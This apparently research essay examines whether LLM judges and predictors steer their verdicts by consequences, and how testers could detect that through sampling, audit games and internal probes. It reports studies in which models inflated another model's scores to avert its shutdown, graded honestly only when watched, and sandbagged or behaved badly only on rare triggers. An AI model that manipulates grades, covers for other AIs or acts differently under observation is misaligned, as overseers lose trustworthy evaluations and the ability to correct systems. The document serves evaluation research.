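Most of the effect comes from one benchmark, HarmBench, where the average shift is −2.7 points, compared with −0.5 on the other, WildGuard. Across 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, response type and consequence, the share labelled unsafe fell in 46, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Gupta and colleagues count the unchanged results as lenient in their significance test, which makes the pattern look more uniform than it is. On a third benchmark, which contains ordinary questions, DeepSeek-V3 judged refusals more harshly, labelling 55.0 per cent unsafe with no stated consequences and 66.3 per cent when low scores meant shutdown.

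Chance may account for part of the largest shift, because DeepSeek-R1 ran with random sampling. If its verdicts changed on reruns as often as those of the judge in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, the standard error for a group of 150 responses would be about 3.8 points. A drop of 9.8 points would then be about 2.6 standard errors, which is not surprising for the largest of 72 results. The experiment also did not test the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence, and judges respond to many things that should not matter. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median judge among five models from 2026 changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance, averaged over twelve tests of bias.

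It is also unclear whether the shift is steering. Gupta and colleagues expected judges to become stricter when high scores would lead to deployment. They found leniency instead, which they interpret as a sign of a trained habit of avoiding conflict. The result is evidence against the judges choosing verdicts to protect users. But a judge choosing verdicts to help the model it was grading would be lenient in all three conditions, since a lenient verdict prevents retraining, prevents shutdown and leads to deployment. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by making high scores lead to shutdown. A judge that favours the model should then become stricter, while one with a habit of avoiding conflict should stay lenient.

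The stated consequences could also change what a judge believes. For instance, a mention of production systems might suggest that the responses come from a carefully trained model. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates beliefs from reports by pressuring a model to make a false statement, then asking about the same proposition three times without the pressure and comparing the answers. A tester could adapt this by keeping the information about the graded model in both questions but saying in one that nobody will use the verdict. If only the verdict with consequences shifts, the judge has probably changed its report and not its belief.

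A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for the 4,560 judgments where the prompt stated them. Reading a judge's reasoning may therefore not reveal what influenced its judgments, though the omission does not show that the judge was hiding an aim. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured responses labelled as human-written or recent, and their explanations never mentioned the labels either.

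Stronger signs of steering come from experiments where language models work as agents and grade another agent. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all the models it tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model without being given that goal. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes them raising a poorly performing model's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. A score increase that occurs just where it prevents a shutdown is harder to explain as a changed estimate of the work's quality.

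*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with four models, replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models did not protect the AI colleague more strongly than the human, so they may have learned a general reluctance to harm someone they have worked with rather than solidarity among AI systems. A grader with this reluctance is still steering, because the score it gives depends on what that score will bring about. These models learned from human text and from rewards for their behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how a network trained only to predict would behave.

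### Searching among networks of equal loss

LawZero's safety bound is the product of two numbers, R and C. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any loss level before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues suggest experiments that could show that either number is too large.

To test a claim that R is small, researchers would collect many networks from random starting points and independent training runs, sort them into narrow bands of equal loss, and search each band for dangerous predictors, especially the bands where training spends most of its time. Finding many in one band would refute the claim. Bengio and colleagues mention stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent, as a possible way to explore the bands.

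A search that finds nothing does not establish that R is small. If researchers took a fair sample of 1,000 networks from a band and found none dangerous, they could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the dangerous share is below about 0.3 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they would need to sample about three million networks and find none dangerous. No feasible amount of sampling could confirm the far smaller fractions in the paper's geometric example. Bengio and colleagues agree that such experiments can refute the claim that R is small but cannot certify it without a structural argument.

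A targeted search can find a dangerous network that a random draw would almost never produce, so the number found does not measure how common such networks are. Dangerous predictors are also hard to recognise. LawZero's definition uses the honest posterior's probabilities to judge how much risk a predictor's answers would add, compared with releasing no answers, and nobody can calculate those probabilities for the real world. The first searches would probably have to use small artificial worlds where researchers can calculate those probabilities exactly.

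To check C, Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether any feature that training responds to, such as the curvature of the loss or the internal state of the optimiser, predicts which networks in a band are dangerous. Suppose a band contains 10,000 networks with the same loss, of which 10 are dangerous, and 5 of those 10 are among the 100 networks with the flattest loss curves. Dangerous networks then make up 5 per cent of the flattest group but 0.1 per cent of the band, so a training method that strongly favoured flat curves could produce dangerous networks from that band up to 50 times as often.

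If no measured feature predicted danger, that would support a small C, but only for those features. Dangerous networks may also be too rare to study this way, so Bengio and colleagues would use stand-ins, such as networks that make a simpler pattern of coordinated errors. Training might affect the stand-ins differently from the dangerous networks.

### Recognised tests and rare triggers

A predictor that recognises a test can answer honestly until the test is over. Fortune reports that in some cases, the models in the peer-preservation experiments graded other models accurately when they believed people were watching, and altered the scores when they believed nobody was. The bank tests are easy to recognise because few real users ask for the effect of six different printed forecasts, or describe a bank for which two different forecasts would be equally accurate.

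Testers can ask about real events and hide the questions among ordinary requests. They can also compare test answers with the forecasts that the predictor gives in normal service, though this requires waiting for outcomes. If testers promise that nobody will read an answer, the predictor may reasonably assign some probability to the promise being false. The promise is at least true if the operators hide some answers at random, as a counterfactual oracle's operators do.

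Random questions are also unlikely to reveal behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. Suppose a predictor steers on only one question in 100,000, perhaps those about a particular bank during a crisis. A test of 1,000 random questions has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Testers can write questions about the situations they fear most, but not about triggers they haven't thought of.

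One way to find out how much a test misses is to try it on predictors deliberately built with the flaw it is meant to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) did this for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. One team trained five models for each game. Some underperformed only under certain conditions, and others were harmless but might have odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the investigators. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. A similar game for predictors could include one that returns 0.80 only when a newspaper will print the forecast, and another that is too pessimistic about banks whether or not its forecasts are published. The game would measure how well testers catch the kinds of steering that the first team thought of.

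### What internal access could add

Testers with access to a network's internal activity could check whether it encodes a different estimate from the one the predictor reports. If the activity consistently encoded a failure probability of 0.60 while the predictor printed 0.80, the gap would be evidence that the predictor altered its answer rather than misestimated the probability.

*Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a study of 64 open-weight models on 14 datasets, suggests that such gaps can be found in judges. On a benchmark where the worse answer looks better, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6 per cent of the time, but researchers could often recover a better judgment from the models' internal activity. This advantage disappeared on two tasks where judges graded one answer at a time against set criteria. The gaps came from misleading surface features, and nothing suggests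 that the judges chose their verdicts for their consequences.

Testers with internal access can also run the readership test more directly. The researchers edited the internal activity of 41 of the judges while the models were running, to see whether their verdicts changed. If testers could locate a predictor's representation of "the newspaper will print this", they could switch it on and off without altering the question. The forecast for the matched bank should stay at 0.60. Testers might suppress a representation of being under test the same way, if the predictor has one they can isolate.

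These methods depend on a representation keeping the same meaning across contexts, which it may not do. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity. Pushing the activity in that direction made the model more likely to answer that statements were factual, but after a conversation about chakras, the same push had the opposite effect. A detector calibrated on sealed forecasts could therefore give wrong results for a forecast that a newspaper is about to print. Testers would need to calibrate it separately on printed forecasts whose correct values they already knew.
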